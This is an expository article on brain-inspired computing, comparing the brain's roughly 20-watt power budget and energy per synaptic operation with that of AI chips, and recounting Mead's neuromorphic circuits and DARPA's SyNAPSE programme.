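# Brain-inspired computing and the brain's energy efficiency as a lesson for AI

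## The brain's power use and the idea of copying it

The adult human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a light bulb. Brain-inspired computing borrows ideas from nervous systems to build computers and programs, and much of its appeal comes from the brain's low power use. Neuromorphic hardware has a structure that copies features of nervous tissue, such as signalling by short pulses or keeping memory beside the processing. People have compared brains with computers since the first electronic computers, but the electricity used by artificial intelligence (AI) has made the comparison more pressing. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, cite a projection that this will more than double by 2030, with AI as a major driver.

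A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another through junctions called synapses. Each neuron combines the signals arriving at its synapses, and when their total effect crosses a threshold it fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along its output fibre to other neurons. Each synapse has a strength, which determines how much an arriving spike affects the neuron, and learning changes these strengths. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, gives two reasons why this arrangement uses little energy. First, signalling uses energy only where it happens, and few neurons fire at any moment. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, puts the average neuron at 0.7 spikes a second. Second, the brain stores learned information in the same synapses that use it, so it doesn't have to fetch that information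 from elsewhere.

Ordinary computers have to fetch data because, in the von Neumann architecture (named after the mathematician John von Neumann), one part of the machine stores data and instructions and another does the arithmetic. Moving data between them takes energy because a chip must charge a wire to send a bit, and a longer wire takes more charge. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, the engineer Carver Mead (2022) estimates that chips spend most of their energy on moving data, and that sending a signal off the chip takes at least a thousand times more energy than sending one within it. People have called this movement of data the von Neumann bottleneck since the computer scientist John Backus coined the phrase in 1978.

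Moving data between memory and processor is a serious problem for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. A model with 10 billion weights (the learned numbers that act as synaptic strengths) takes up 10 gigabytes at eight bits per weight. Nvidia's H100, a processor built for AI, has only 50 megabytes in its largest on-chip cache, so it must repeatedly load the weights from separate memory as the model generates text. Operators reduce the data movement per request by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that they share each loading of the weights.

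### Four quantities that comparisons run together

Power is the rate at which a system uses energy, measured in watts. Energy per operation is the energy used in one elementary step, such as one multiplication and addition in a chip, or one spike arriving at one synapse (a synaptic operation). Energy per task is the total used to complete a piece of work, such as solving a problem. Energy to learn is all the energy a system uses to become able to do the work.

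Both popular comparisons and specialists switch from one of these to another. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, compares the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours used to train a leading language model with the brain's 20 watts. Gigawatt-hours measure an amount of energy and watts measure a rate, so calculating a ratio requires choosing how long the brain runs. Over 25 years, 20 watts comes to 4.4 megawatt-hours, and the training run uses about 11,000 times as much. Olin-Ammentorp prefers to count the whole body, at 100 watts, because a learner also needs eyes and hands, which cuts the ratio to about 2,300. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) also compares the brain's watts with the hundreds of megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3. A box in *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) makes a better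 comparison by fixing the energy at 1,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for six years or train the language model BERT for 80 hours on 64 processors.

A machine can draw more power than a brain and still use less energy on a task. Yang and Armour gave language models problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and measured how much energy the processors used. Among models that scored above 80%, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours, depending on the model and the hardware. A 20-watt brain uses 1.5 watt-hours in four and a half minutes and 50 watt-hours in two and a half hours. If a good contestant needs ten minutes for a problem, their brain uses 3.3 watt-hours, which is more than the most efficient model uses but a fifteenth of what the least efficient one uses.

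The contestant's brain draws far less power than the machine. A single H100, one of the processor types in those tests, draws 700 watts when fully running, as much as 35 brains. The machine makes up for this with speed. At 700 watts, it takes less than eight seconds to use 1.5 watt-hours, and batching lets one processor work on many problems at once. The measurement covers only the processors. Google's figures, which Yang and Armour cite, put the total energy for serving a model at about 1.7 times that of its active processors, and in this example the most efficient model would still use less energy than the contestant's brain. The comparison excludes both the model's training and the contestant's schooling.

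Estimates of how much energy the brain uses for a task also depend on what one chooses to count. According to *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing*, concentrating hard on a task raises local energy use in the brain by less than 10%. Counting only that increase makes the brain's energy use look at least ten times lower than counting the full 20 watts. Olin-Ammentorp counts the full amount, arguing that a thinking brain must also see, hear and keep the body going. That seems the fairer choice for a comparison with a whole machine.

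### From von Neumann's comparison to Mead's circuits

Von Neumann had nerve cells in mind when he wrote *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), about a planned computer that would hold its program in memory. According to a biographical account from Carleton College, he borrowed words such as "organ" and "neuron" for its parts and used the logical symbols that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had developed for networks in the brain. His widow recalls, in a preface reproduced in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, that Yale invited him to give its Silliman Lectures in the spring of 1956. He returned to the subject in the text for these lectures, which became *The Computer and the Brain* (1958).

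Von Neumann estimated that the brain uses about 10 watts and has about 10 billion neurons, or a billionth of a watt per neuron. A transistor of his day used perhaps a tenth of a watt. He judged that natural components used 10⁸ to 10⁹ times less power than artificial ones, but that artificial ones were 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster. Dividing the first ratio by the second, he found that natural components could perform about 10,000 times as many actions for the same power in the same time. He concluded that an efficient natural machine will have many slow parts working in parallel, while an efficient artificial one will have fewer, faster parts working in sequence. He also warned that this ratio overstates the brain's advantage, because some calculations have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and adding parts doesn't speed those up.

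He was equally interested in precision. Neurons convey quantities by how often they spike, which he thought was accurate to two or three decimal places at most. The computers he knew needed ten or twelve to keep errors from accumulating. He inferred that the brain must reach its results in far fewer successive steps, using some form of calculation unlike ordinary mathematics. He only compared brains with computers and offered no plan for a brain-like machine. He could hardly have offered one, since he did not know where in the nervous system memory was located.

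Mead's 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* set out a plan for copying the brain in what he called "neuromorphic systems". He started from energy per operation. A typical microprocessor did 10 million operations a second on about 1 watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. He estimated that the brain did some 10¹⁶ operations a second on a few watts, counting each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one operation. That is roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, about a billionth of what the microprocessor used.

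The transistor itself accounted for little of the billionfold gap in efficiency. Switching one took about 10⁻¹³ joules, and Mead expected this to fall within ten years to 10⁻¹⁵, which is close to the figure for nerve tissue. A factor of a million came from the way digital designers use transistors. About a hundredfold of this loss occurs because most of the energy goes into charging the wires between transistors. The other ten-thousandfold occurs because a digital machine switches about 10,000 transistors to perform one operation.

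Shorter wires and more local programs could recover the factor of a hundred, including in digital chips. To recover the factor of ten thousand, Mead turned to analogue circuits, which represent a number by the size of a voltage or current instead of a string of ones and zeros. A digital multiplier uses transistors only as on-off switches and needs thousands of them to do arithmetic. But the physics of a single transistor can already compute something useful. The current through it rises exponentially with the voltage that controls it, and the current through a nerve membrane behaves the same way. Currents that meet in one wire add together, so addition needs no extra circuitry. A designer who uses these effects for arithmetic can replace thousands of transistors with a few.

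This approach is less accurate because no two transistors are quite alike. To compensate, Mead proposed that the circuit adjust itself continually, as he believed nervous systems do. His group's silicon retina, a chip that brings out contrast and edges in an image, used about 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation. That was one ten-thousandth of the energy used by digital chips made with the same technology, but a hundred thousand times his estimate for the brain.

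The complaint about wires has held up, and Zador and colleagues still name the traffic between memory and processor as the root of AI's inefficiency. But Mead was too pessimistic about digital chips. He thought they would stop improving near 10⁻⁹ joules per operation, whereas Olin-Ammentorp's survey of 170 AI processors includes some that use about 3 × 10⁻¹³, though on numbers only four or eight bits long.

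The often-cited factor of a billion also depends heavily on how many operations the brain is assumed to perform. Olin-Ammentorp assumes that the brain uses 20 watts and has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and that each neuron spikes 0.7 times a second. This gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each synaptic operation, which is 300 to 3,000 times Mead's figure.

Analogue circuits do save energy, but so far only on a small scale. In his 2022 review, Mead describes an analogue array from 2011 that ran trained networks on a thousandth of the energy used by the best digital designs of the time. He estimates that a large analogue chip, which nobody had yet built, might use 10,000 times less power than a digital one. Errors in analogue circuits accumulate from stage to stage, whereas digital circuits restore each signal to a clean one or zero at every step. Mead left open how much these errors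 would affect a very deep network.

### Three aims under one name

Mead remarks in the same review that people have meant very different things by a machine that "works like the brain." At least three aims are called brain-inspired, and achieving one may not advance the others.

Some researchers build circuits to help explain the brain. They design a circuit on the principles they believe nervous tissue uses, then test whether it behaves like the tissue. Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues (1989), in *Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits*, offered analogue chips partly as a way to study and simulate biological systems. The silicon retina did rather well on this test, reproducing several optical illusions that people see, including the false light and dark bands that appear beside an edge.

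Others want hardware that uses less energy, and they judge it by joules per task. The pixels in an event camera, for example, work like cells in the retina and signal only changes in the scene, so the sensor needs a fraction of the power of an ordinary video camera. That saving counts as a success even if nobody learns anything new about vision. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the SyNAPSE programme from 2008 to 2014 to pursue both an understanding of the brain and more efficient hardware.

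The third aim is more capable AI. Zador and colleagues use the term NeuroAI for research that takes principles from neuroscience to advance AI, and also uses AI to study the brain. They want systems that keep learning after training and can handle the physical world, and energy is one of several concerns. Their favourite precedents include convolutional networks, the image-recognition programs that grew out of findings about the layered organisation of the visual cortex. Those programs became useful on ordinary digital processors and used considerable power, so they did not inherit the brain's energy efficiency.

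### What people infer from 20 watts

People now argue that general AI is possible because the brain works on very little energy and engineers can learn and copy its methods. General AI means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some add that such a system may be near.

Whether the brain is more efficient than machines depends on what is measured, since the AIME figures put machines ahead of a person on one measure and behind on another. Copying the brain also requires knowledge that may be a long way off. Mead held that electronics can emulate anything the nervous system does, "if we understand the principles of neural information processing", but he expected understanding of the brain to lag well behind the technology. Critics add that copying may be the wrong approach anyway, like gluing feathers to the wings of an aeroplane. Olin-Ammentorp replies that carrier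 pigeons delivered small parcels for centuries, a job no aeroplane could do before drones. This is a fair defence of brain-like chips for special jobs, but a weaker defence of them as a route to general AI.

The brain shows that a physical system can think, and it would show this just as well if it used two kilowatts instead of 20 watts. Its low power use matters for how much a machine of that ability must cost to run, how many of them the world could afford, and so perhaps when they arrive. It affects the date only if AI now lacks computing power or energy, rather than an idea that nobody has had. The conclusion could also be true even if copying the brain fails. Olin-Ammentorp grants that many of the advances behind modern AI have no clear parallel in biology, so general AI might be developed with very little borrowed from the brain.

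## Why the brain needs so little power

### How physiologists arrive at 20 watts

Physiologists calculate a living brain's power from the fuel it uses, almost entirely glucose, because they cannot measure the power directly. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, takes 77 milligrams a minute as the typical glucose uptake of a young adult's brain. A milligram of glucose releases about 15.6 joules when it combines fully with oxygen, so the brain takes in about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts.

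To see where the brain uses glucose, researchers inject a radioactive compound similar to glucose that cells absorb but cannot fully break down. It stays in the tissue, where a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner can locate it. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, review such measurements and estimate that the whole brain uses about 17 watts. They caution that the tracer shows only the first steps of glucose breakdown.

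Some publications give much lower figures because they count only the energy in adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that directly powers most of a cell's work. Cells use glucose to make ATP and lose energy in the process. Levy and Calvert (2021) tallied these losses in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. According to the summary in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), they start from 17 watts of glucose. About 11% of it never combines with oxygen, 8.9 watts turn into heat, and 6.2 watts reach ATP. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) also counts only the energy in ATP but assumes smaller losses, and gets 9.6 watts. The glucose figure is the right one for comparison with a machine, since an electricity meter also measures the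 energy that the machine's power supply wastes.

Jamadar and colleagues conclude that a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by about 5% over rest, which is less than one watt. *The restless brain* credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with finding, more than 50 years earlier, that hard thinking barely changes the total. Energy use varies more within single regions. Lennie cites scans in which the visual cortex used about 50% more glucose when people went from darkness to a rich, flickering pattern. But while the regions that a task needs use more energy, some others use less, and the total stays nearly level.

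Jamadar and colleagues point to theoretical work in which the brain's constant background activity keeps neurons ready to respond. A quieter brain would use less energy, but it would be slow to start on anything new. On this view, thinking takes substantial energy, because most of the 20 watts goes to keeping the brain ready to think at short notice.

### What the energy pays for

A neuron works like a leaky battery. It keeps sodium ions outside and potassium ions inside, which leaves its interior about 60 millivolts negative. A pump in the membrane maintains this difference, using one ATP molecule to push three sodium ions out and bring two potassium ions in. When a spike passes, or when a synapse opens channels in the receiving cell, sodium flows in without using ATP. The cell uses energy afterwards to pump the sodium back out.

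This makes it possible to draw up an energy budget by counting ions. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, did this for rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and synapses. They estimated how many ions cross the membrane in each kind of event, how much ATP it takes to move them back, and how often the event happens. By their estimate, spikes use 47% of the energy, the currents that synapses set off in receiving cells use 34%, maintaining the resting voltage uses 13%, and recycling the chemical messenger glutamate uses 3%.

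They also calculated that if every neuron in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) fired one more spike a second, each 100 grams of grey matter would need another 145 millilitres of oxygen an hour. Cells make about five ATP molecules per molecule of oxygen, so this comes to about 5.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage* lists the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, as using 33 to 50 micromoles per gram per minute. One more spike a second would therefore increase its energy use by between a tenth and a sixth.

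Later work has changed the ranking of the items in the brain's energy budget. Attwell and Laughlin based their estimate of the energy used by a spike on the squid's giant axon (an axon is a neuron's output fibre). *Synapses* explains that the squid's sodium and potassium channels are open together for part of the spike, so ions flow in and out needlessly. The overlap is much shorter in vertebrates. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports measurements in which the sodium entering during a spike was only 25% above the theoretical minimum. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, adds that the early budgets assumed too low a chance that a spike releases any transmitter at a synapse, and so underestimated the energy synapses use.

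In the newer energy budget from Jamadar and colleagues, synaptic transmission uses 49% of grey matter's energy and spikes use only 9%. Maintaining resting voltages takes 20%, and housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out molecules, takes 11%. White matter, the bundles of long fibres that connect distant regions, uses 82% of its energy for resting voltages and housekeeping.

This estimate of the energy spent on housekeeping may be too low. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one maintenance process after another in slices of rat brain and measured how much oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cells' internal skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for another 18%. The rats' brains were still growing, so these shares may be smaller in adults. Even so, Engl and colleagues hold that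 only about half of the brain's energy goes directly to processing information.

### How many spikes the cortex can afford

Lennie started from the energy that the human neocortex uses and estimated how many spikes it could support, rather than assuming a firing rate and adding up the energy.

He scaled the rodent figures up because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. By this estimate, one spike in a human neuron uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Of these, 52% go to the currents it triggers at some 17,500 synapses and 33% to its passage along the axon. The neocortex uses 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Experiments with a drug that stops the ion pump show that pumping uses about half of this, or 1.7 × 10²¹. Maintaining resting voltages uses 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes (calculated from unrounded figures). Each spike requires 2.2 billion ATP molecules for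 pumping, so this is enough for the neocortex's 19 billion neurons to fire an average of 0.16 times per second each, or about once every six seconds.

Neurons working on a task can fire 50 or more times a second. The neocortex has enough energy for only one in 312 of its neurons to fire at that rate, provided the rest don't fire at all. If its neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at an average of 13 they would use more than the whole body does.

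The exact figure of 0.16 is not very reliable, since it comes from subtracting one large number from another that is only slightly larger. If pumping took 40% of the energy instead of 50%, the sustainable rate would drop to 0.02. At 60% it would be 0.30. Lennie also tried a set of assumptions that all reduce the energy used per spike, and got 0.94. The squid correction has a limited effect, because his numbers would still allow only about 0.27 even if spikes used no energy to travel along axons and dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs).

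Electrode recordings usually show higher firing rates. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites rodent recordings with averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes a second. Lennie argues that electrodes detect active neurons more easily than silent ones, so recordings overstate the average. Rodents can also sustain higher rates than humans, because a spike in a rat uses less than a third as much energy and rat cortex uses three times as much glucose per gram. Olin-Ammentorp's figure for the human brain, 0.7 spikes a second, is above Lennie's best estimate but does not exceed his highest.

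### Communication and computation

We can also divide the energy budget by purpose. A neuron combines its inputs, which resembles computing, and sends the result elsewhere, which is communication. In the first version of their audit, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated that computation uses 0.2 watts of ATP energy and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. A later draft, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. The published paper includes this ratio of 35 in its title.

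The ratio depends heavily on what counts as computation. Their audit puts ATP energy use at 3.1 watts for the cortex's grey matter and 1.9 watts for its white matter. Jamadar and colleagues attribute 49% of grey matter's energy use to synaptic transmission. If all of that counted as computation, computation would take 1.5 watts, and everything else in the cortex would use only a little over twice as much. Moving signals would still take more energy than combining them, but not 35 times as much.

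### The energy of a synaptic operation

Engineers want a single figure for the brain that they can compare with a chip's energy per operation. The usual choice is the energy per synaptic operation, which is the brain's total power divided by the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second. Olin-Ammentorp derives a range for this figure in three steps.

- The brain has 86 billion neurons that fire on average 0.7 times a second, which makes 60 billion spikes a second.
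- It has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, or about 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. Each spike arrives at that many synapses, so there are 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second.
- Dividing by 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations a second per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so these are also operations per joule, and one operation takes 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

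The number of neurons cancels out, so the energy per operation is the power divided by the product of the number of synapses and the firing rate. Chipmakers commonly count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, which would double the brain's operations per second per watt.

With the power fixed at 20 watts, the result changes as follows.

| Average spikes per second | With 10¹⁴ synapses | With 10¹⁵ synapses |
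|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (Lennie's best estimate for human neocortex) | 1.25 pJ | 0.125 pJ |
| 0.7 (Olin-Ammentorp's figure) | 0.29 pJ | 0.029 pJ |
| 4 (Attwell and Laughlin's assumption for rodents) | 0.05 pJ | 0.005 pJ |

The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 250. Of the two uncertainties, the synapse count is easier to reduce, because researchers can measure energy use and synapse density in the same piece of tissue. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, did this for primate cortex and found that each synapse uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second. Lennie's figures for human neocortex imply about 170,000, which is within that range, so the firing rate is the main remaining unknown. At 0.7 spikes a second, Karbowski's range gives about 0.035 to 0.06 picojoules per operation, near the bottom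 of Olin-Ammentorp's range. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes a second, Lennie's own figures give 0.17 picojoules per operation.

All of these figures are averages that include a share of the brain's upkeep energy in each operation. The extra energy needed for one more operation is much smaller. In Lennie's energy budget, a spike uses about 0.37 nanojoules of glucose energy, which is 0.02 picojoules for each synapse it reaches, or an eighth of his average. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* gives a similar figure of 26 femtojoules (0.026 picojoules) for one synaptic event, but this is hardly independent support, because the same number follows from the ion counts that Lennie took from Attwell and Laughlin. A comparison between a brain and a chip is therefore fair only if both figures include the energy used while idle, or neither does.

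### The design features, and what each one costs

**Sparse activity** saves energy because a silent neuron doesn't trigger currents that the pump must reverse. Firing ten spikes in a fifth of a second takes more than 100 times the energy a neuron uses to maintain its resting voltage over the same period. A brain could represent the same things with fewer neurons if more of them were active together, but the extra spikes would use more energy than the brain would save by having fewer neurons. Lennie cites calculations that put the best share of active neurons at between 1% and 4%.

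Sparse activity requires a large amount of tissue that is inactive most of the time. Lennie estimates that spikes and their effects account for only about 13% of the neocortex's energy use, and that most of the rest goes to upkeep. He also suggests that the limited number of spikes is one reason for attention, since the brain lacks the energy to keep much of its tissue active at once.

Engineers imitate this with event-driven circuits, which work only when a signal arrives. Mixture-of-experts models do something similar in software, using only some of their weights for each piece of text. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) presents a graph in which the energy use of ordinary AI processors grows with the square of the number of artificial neurons, while the brain's grows in proportion to its number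 of neurons. The processors' energy use grows this way because every unit is connected to every other, so twice as many units need four times as many connections. A brain avoids this because each neuron has only around 10,000 inputs, however large the brain is. But skipping work on a chip saves less energy than it seems to, since idle transistors leak current and today's processors work best when they multiply full blocks of numbers.

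**Memory at the synapse** removes the need to fetch stored values, which is the brain's clearest energy advantage over chips. A synapse's strength depends on its physical properties, such as how many receptors the receiving side has. An arriving spike therefore produces a current in proportion to that strength, and the currents from many synapses add up on the membrane. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. The addition takes less energy than a synaptic operation in the brain (30 to 300 femtojoules), but the fetch takes between 4,000 and 40,000 times as much as a synaptic operation.

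In exchange, every connection needs its own living hardware, which the brain must supply with energy even when it is idle. A brain also cannot copy its synapses to another brain, or use one set of them to serve a thousand users at once, as a processor can by batching requests. In-memory computing is the engineering counterpart. It stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and adds up the currents in a shared wire. The difficulty is capacity, since Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, whereas the largest of the AI processors he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes. The fast memory right beside a processor's arithmetic units needs six transistors for every bit, so little of it fits there.

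**Short wiring in three dimensions** saves energy because the energy needed to send a spike rises with the surface area of the fibre. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about four kilometres of axon, and most of its connections are local. Laying the same circuit out flat would make many of those connections longer.

Signals still have to travel farther in larger brains. A spike in human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in a rat, and *Beyond scaling* describes how the volume of long-range wiring grows faster than that of the tissue it connects. Chip designers shorten wires by stacking layers of memory and logic, but heat soon limits this approach. The brain largely avoids that problem because the neocortex gives off only about 0.02 watts per cubic centimetre and blood runs through all of it. The brain's compact design thus both reduces power use and depends on it being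 low.

The brain saves energy by running at **low voltage**, because the energy needed to charge a wire or a membrane rises with the square of the voltage. A spike changes the membrane's voltage by roughly a tenth of a volt, whereas digital chips use somewhat under one volt. At a tenth of the voltage, the same wire would take a hundredth of the energy. The brain loses part of this gain because a cell membrane is so thin that it stores much more charge per millimetre than a chip's wire at the same voltage.

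Chips cannot simply run at voltages as low as the brain's. At room temperature a transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so with a swing of only 100 millivolts it would never turn properly off, and billions of such transistors would leak all the time. Mead's analogue circuits operate in this low-voltage range, where transistors are slow and poorly matched. Neurons leak too. In Lennie's energy budget, 38% of the neocortex's energy goes to maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and their supporting cells.

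Slow parts take less energy to keep ready. A membrane with half as many open channels leaks half as much and needs half the pumping, but takes twice as long to respond to an input. A chip designer can make a similar trade by lowering the clock speed and voltage together, then adding more units to make up for the lost speed. This requires more silicon and is subject to von Neumann's limit on work that has to be done in sequence.

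**Unreliable synapses** save energy because a spike that releases no transmitter sets off no current in the receiving cell. Lennie assumes that half of all arriving spikes fail to release transmitter. Raising the failure rate from 20% to 80% would double the firing rate that the neocortex's energy supply could sustain, from 0.12 to 0.24 spikes per neuron per second. A neuron with thousands of inputs can tolerate many failures because they tend to average out. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* finds that a simulated network that learns to recognise objects in images conveys more of the relevant information per unit of energy when its synapses fail at random.

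Because individual synapses are unreliable, the brain needs many of them to carry what a few dependable ones could. Engineers can also let circuits make occasional errors by running them below their safe voltage, which suits neural networks better than applications that need exact results, such as banking. Even the brain's unreliable signalling uses far more energy than the physical minimum, known as the Landauer limit. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), sending one bit through a synapse takes about 100,000 times the thermal energy of a single molecule.

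**Low precision** also saves energy. In any noisy system, halving the random error of an average takes four times as many signals, so each additional bit of precision quadruples the energy. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Digital circuits also gain from shorter numbers, since a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.

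AI engineers have adopted low precision more fully than the other features, as the four- and eight-bit chips in Olin-Ammentorp's survey show. Trained models tolerate the rounding fairly well, although training usually needs higher precision than running does. The brain also limits the effect of its imprecision by sending results as all-or-nothing spikes, which *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* calls effectively digital signals. A spike is as strong at the end of an axon as at the start, so errors from the analogue arithmetic inside one neuron do not grow on the way to the next.

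### Does a synapse do more than multiply?

Everything in the table above treats the arrival of a spike as one multiplication and addition, which Olin-Ammentorp admits is "undoubtedly reductive". If a synapse does more, the brain does more computation per joule than the count suggests.

There is good evidence that a biological neuron does more computation than an artificial one. Chiel and colleagues describe how a synapse strengthens or weakens for 10 to 100 milliseconds after recent spikes, which lets it pass some rhythms and block others. A neuron's dendrites can also process inputs separately in many places before the cell body combines them. Artificial neurons mostly lack both abilities. If moving signals takes more energy than combining them, a neuron that does more work before sending a signal saves energy overall, which could explain why evolution would favour these abilities. *Dendritic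 nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes giving artificial networks active dendrites for the same reason.

Nobody knows how large the correction should be. If each arrival were worth ten multiplications, the brain would use 0.003 to 0.03 picojoules per multiplication. If it were worth a hundred, the figure would be a tenth of that. But half of the arrivals may transmit nothing, and where many synapses carry the same message to average out noise, one accurate multiplication on a chip could replace several of them. The count may therefore overstate the useful work in some circuits and understate it in others. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, doubt that a chip's unit of operations per second suits nervous systems at all.

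Chiel and colleagues, one of whom is Coggan, nevertheless estimate that imitating a human brain on present hardware would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The estimate builds on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. Much of that energy would go on reproducing the behaviour of membranes and channels, and nobody has shown that a machine needs those details to think. Similarly, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would take far more energy than doing the sum. So the objection weakens any claim that chips have caught up with the brain per operation, but it cannot establish how far ahead the brain is. Establishing that requires measuring both on the same task, which avoids having to decide how many operations to count for each synapse.

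## What DARPA's SyNAPSE programme promised and delivered

A good test of the brain's design would be to build a machine that copies its features and does the same work. DARPA set out to build such a machine in 2008, in a programme called Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics, or SyNAPSE. "Plastic" means able to change its connections, as synapses do when an animal learns.

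### Two lines of research called cognitive computing

DARPA already had a line of research called cognitive computing, with different aims. In 2003 it began Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), a programme to write software assistants that would improve with use. Its best-known project was CALO, led by the research institute SRI International. The team wanted CALO to sort a manager's email, prepare for meetings and learn that person's habits. An SRI spin-off used some of the research to create the voice assistant Siri. In 2005 DARPA added Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), which drew on psychology and neuroscience to design the overall structure of a reasoning program.

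Both programmes concerned software and did not aim for low power, whereas SyNAPSE concerned hardware. DARPA's (2008) catalogue of programmes for 2008 and 2009 listed "Cognitive Computing" under the goal of raising the "tooth to tail ratio", which means needing fewer support staff for each fighting soldier. At least one contractor, HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, worked on BICA before it joined SyNAPSE (Nanowerk, 2008).

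IBM added to the confusion by calling its SyNAPSE project "Cognitive Computing via Synaptronics and Supercomputing". Dharmendra Modha, who led the project, used the phrase to mean finding the brain's algorithm first and then applying it to problems. Modha (2008) explained in *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program* that AI researchers work the other way round, choosing a problem and then looking for an algorithm that solves it.

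### What DARPA asked for

DARPA published its call for proposals in April 2008. Modha (2008), in *SyNAPSE*, quotes the call's premise that programmable machines are "less efficient by a factor of one million to one billion" than biological systems in complex, real-world environments. The passage doesn't define efficiency or give a calculation, though the upper figure matches Mead's 1990 estimate.

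DARPA wanted a machine that used little power and could learn. It argued that ordinary computers used too much power and needed people to write an algorithm for everything they did, whereas a brain finds the regularities in its surroundings by itself. In its programme summary, DARPA attributed the brain's low power use to sparse activity. It refused to fund research that would mainly bring gradual improvements to existing technology.

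According to a 2010 blog post, *DARPA’s 2 liter, 1KW, 10^14 synapse AGI brain*, DARPA's call also specified a system with 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses that would fit into two litres and draw less than one kilowatt. The human neocortex has about twice as many neurons, and 10¹⁴ is at the low end of estimates for the number of synapses in the whole brain.

One kilowatt would run 50 brains. Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, it is 10 picowatts per synapse, compared with 0.2 in a brain with the same number. If ordinary machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than brains, a machine only 50 times less efficient than a brain would be 20,000 to 20 million times more efficient than ordinary ones. The neuron and synapse counts, volume and power don't specify how well the machine must see, plan or reason, though the blog's author took them to be a plan for general AI (AGI).

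### Teams, money and the search for an artificial synapse

DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, HRL and Hewlett-Packard (HP). IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) says the teams were competing, as is usual in DARPA projects. Boston University worked for both HP and HRL, while IBM brought in researchers from five other universities.

Sources differ on how much funding DARPA awarded. DARPA's *Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics (SyNAPSE)* (2008), the notice of HRL's contract, set a ceiling of $16.2 million. DARPA's notice for IBM, published under the same title later that month, set a ceiling of $4.9 million. Press reports usually put HRL's first award at $5.9 million and its second at $10.7 million. The total of $16.6 million is close to the ceiling in HRL's notice, which therefore probably covered both stages.

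IBM received about $16 million more for the next stage. International Business Times' *DARPA Awards $21 Million for IBM Cat Brain SyNAPSE Project* reports about $21 million for the stage after that. A report carried by MacSurfer puts the last stage at a further $12 million and the total at about $53 million, close to the $54 million sum of all the individual awards.

The first stage, which the teams called phase 0, was mainly a search for a tiny electronic part that could act as a synapse. Later stages were to combine such parts into small circuits, then a chip, then systems of many chips. HP's candidate for the synapse was the memristor, a resistor whose resistance changes with the current that has passed through it and stays at the new value. A memristor can therefore store the strength of a connection where the signal passes, as a synapse does.

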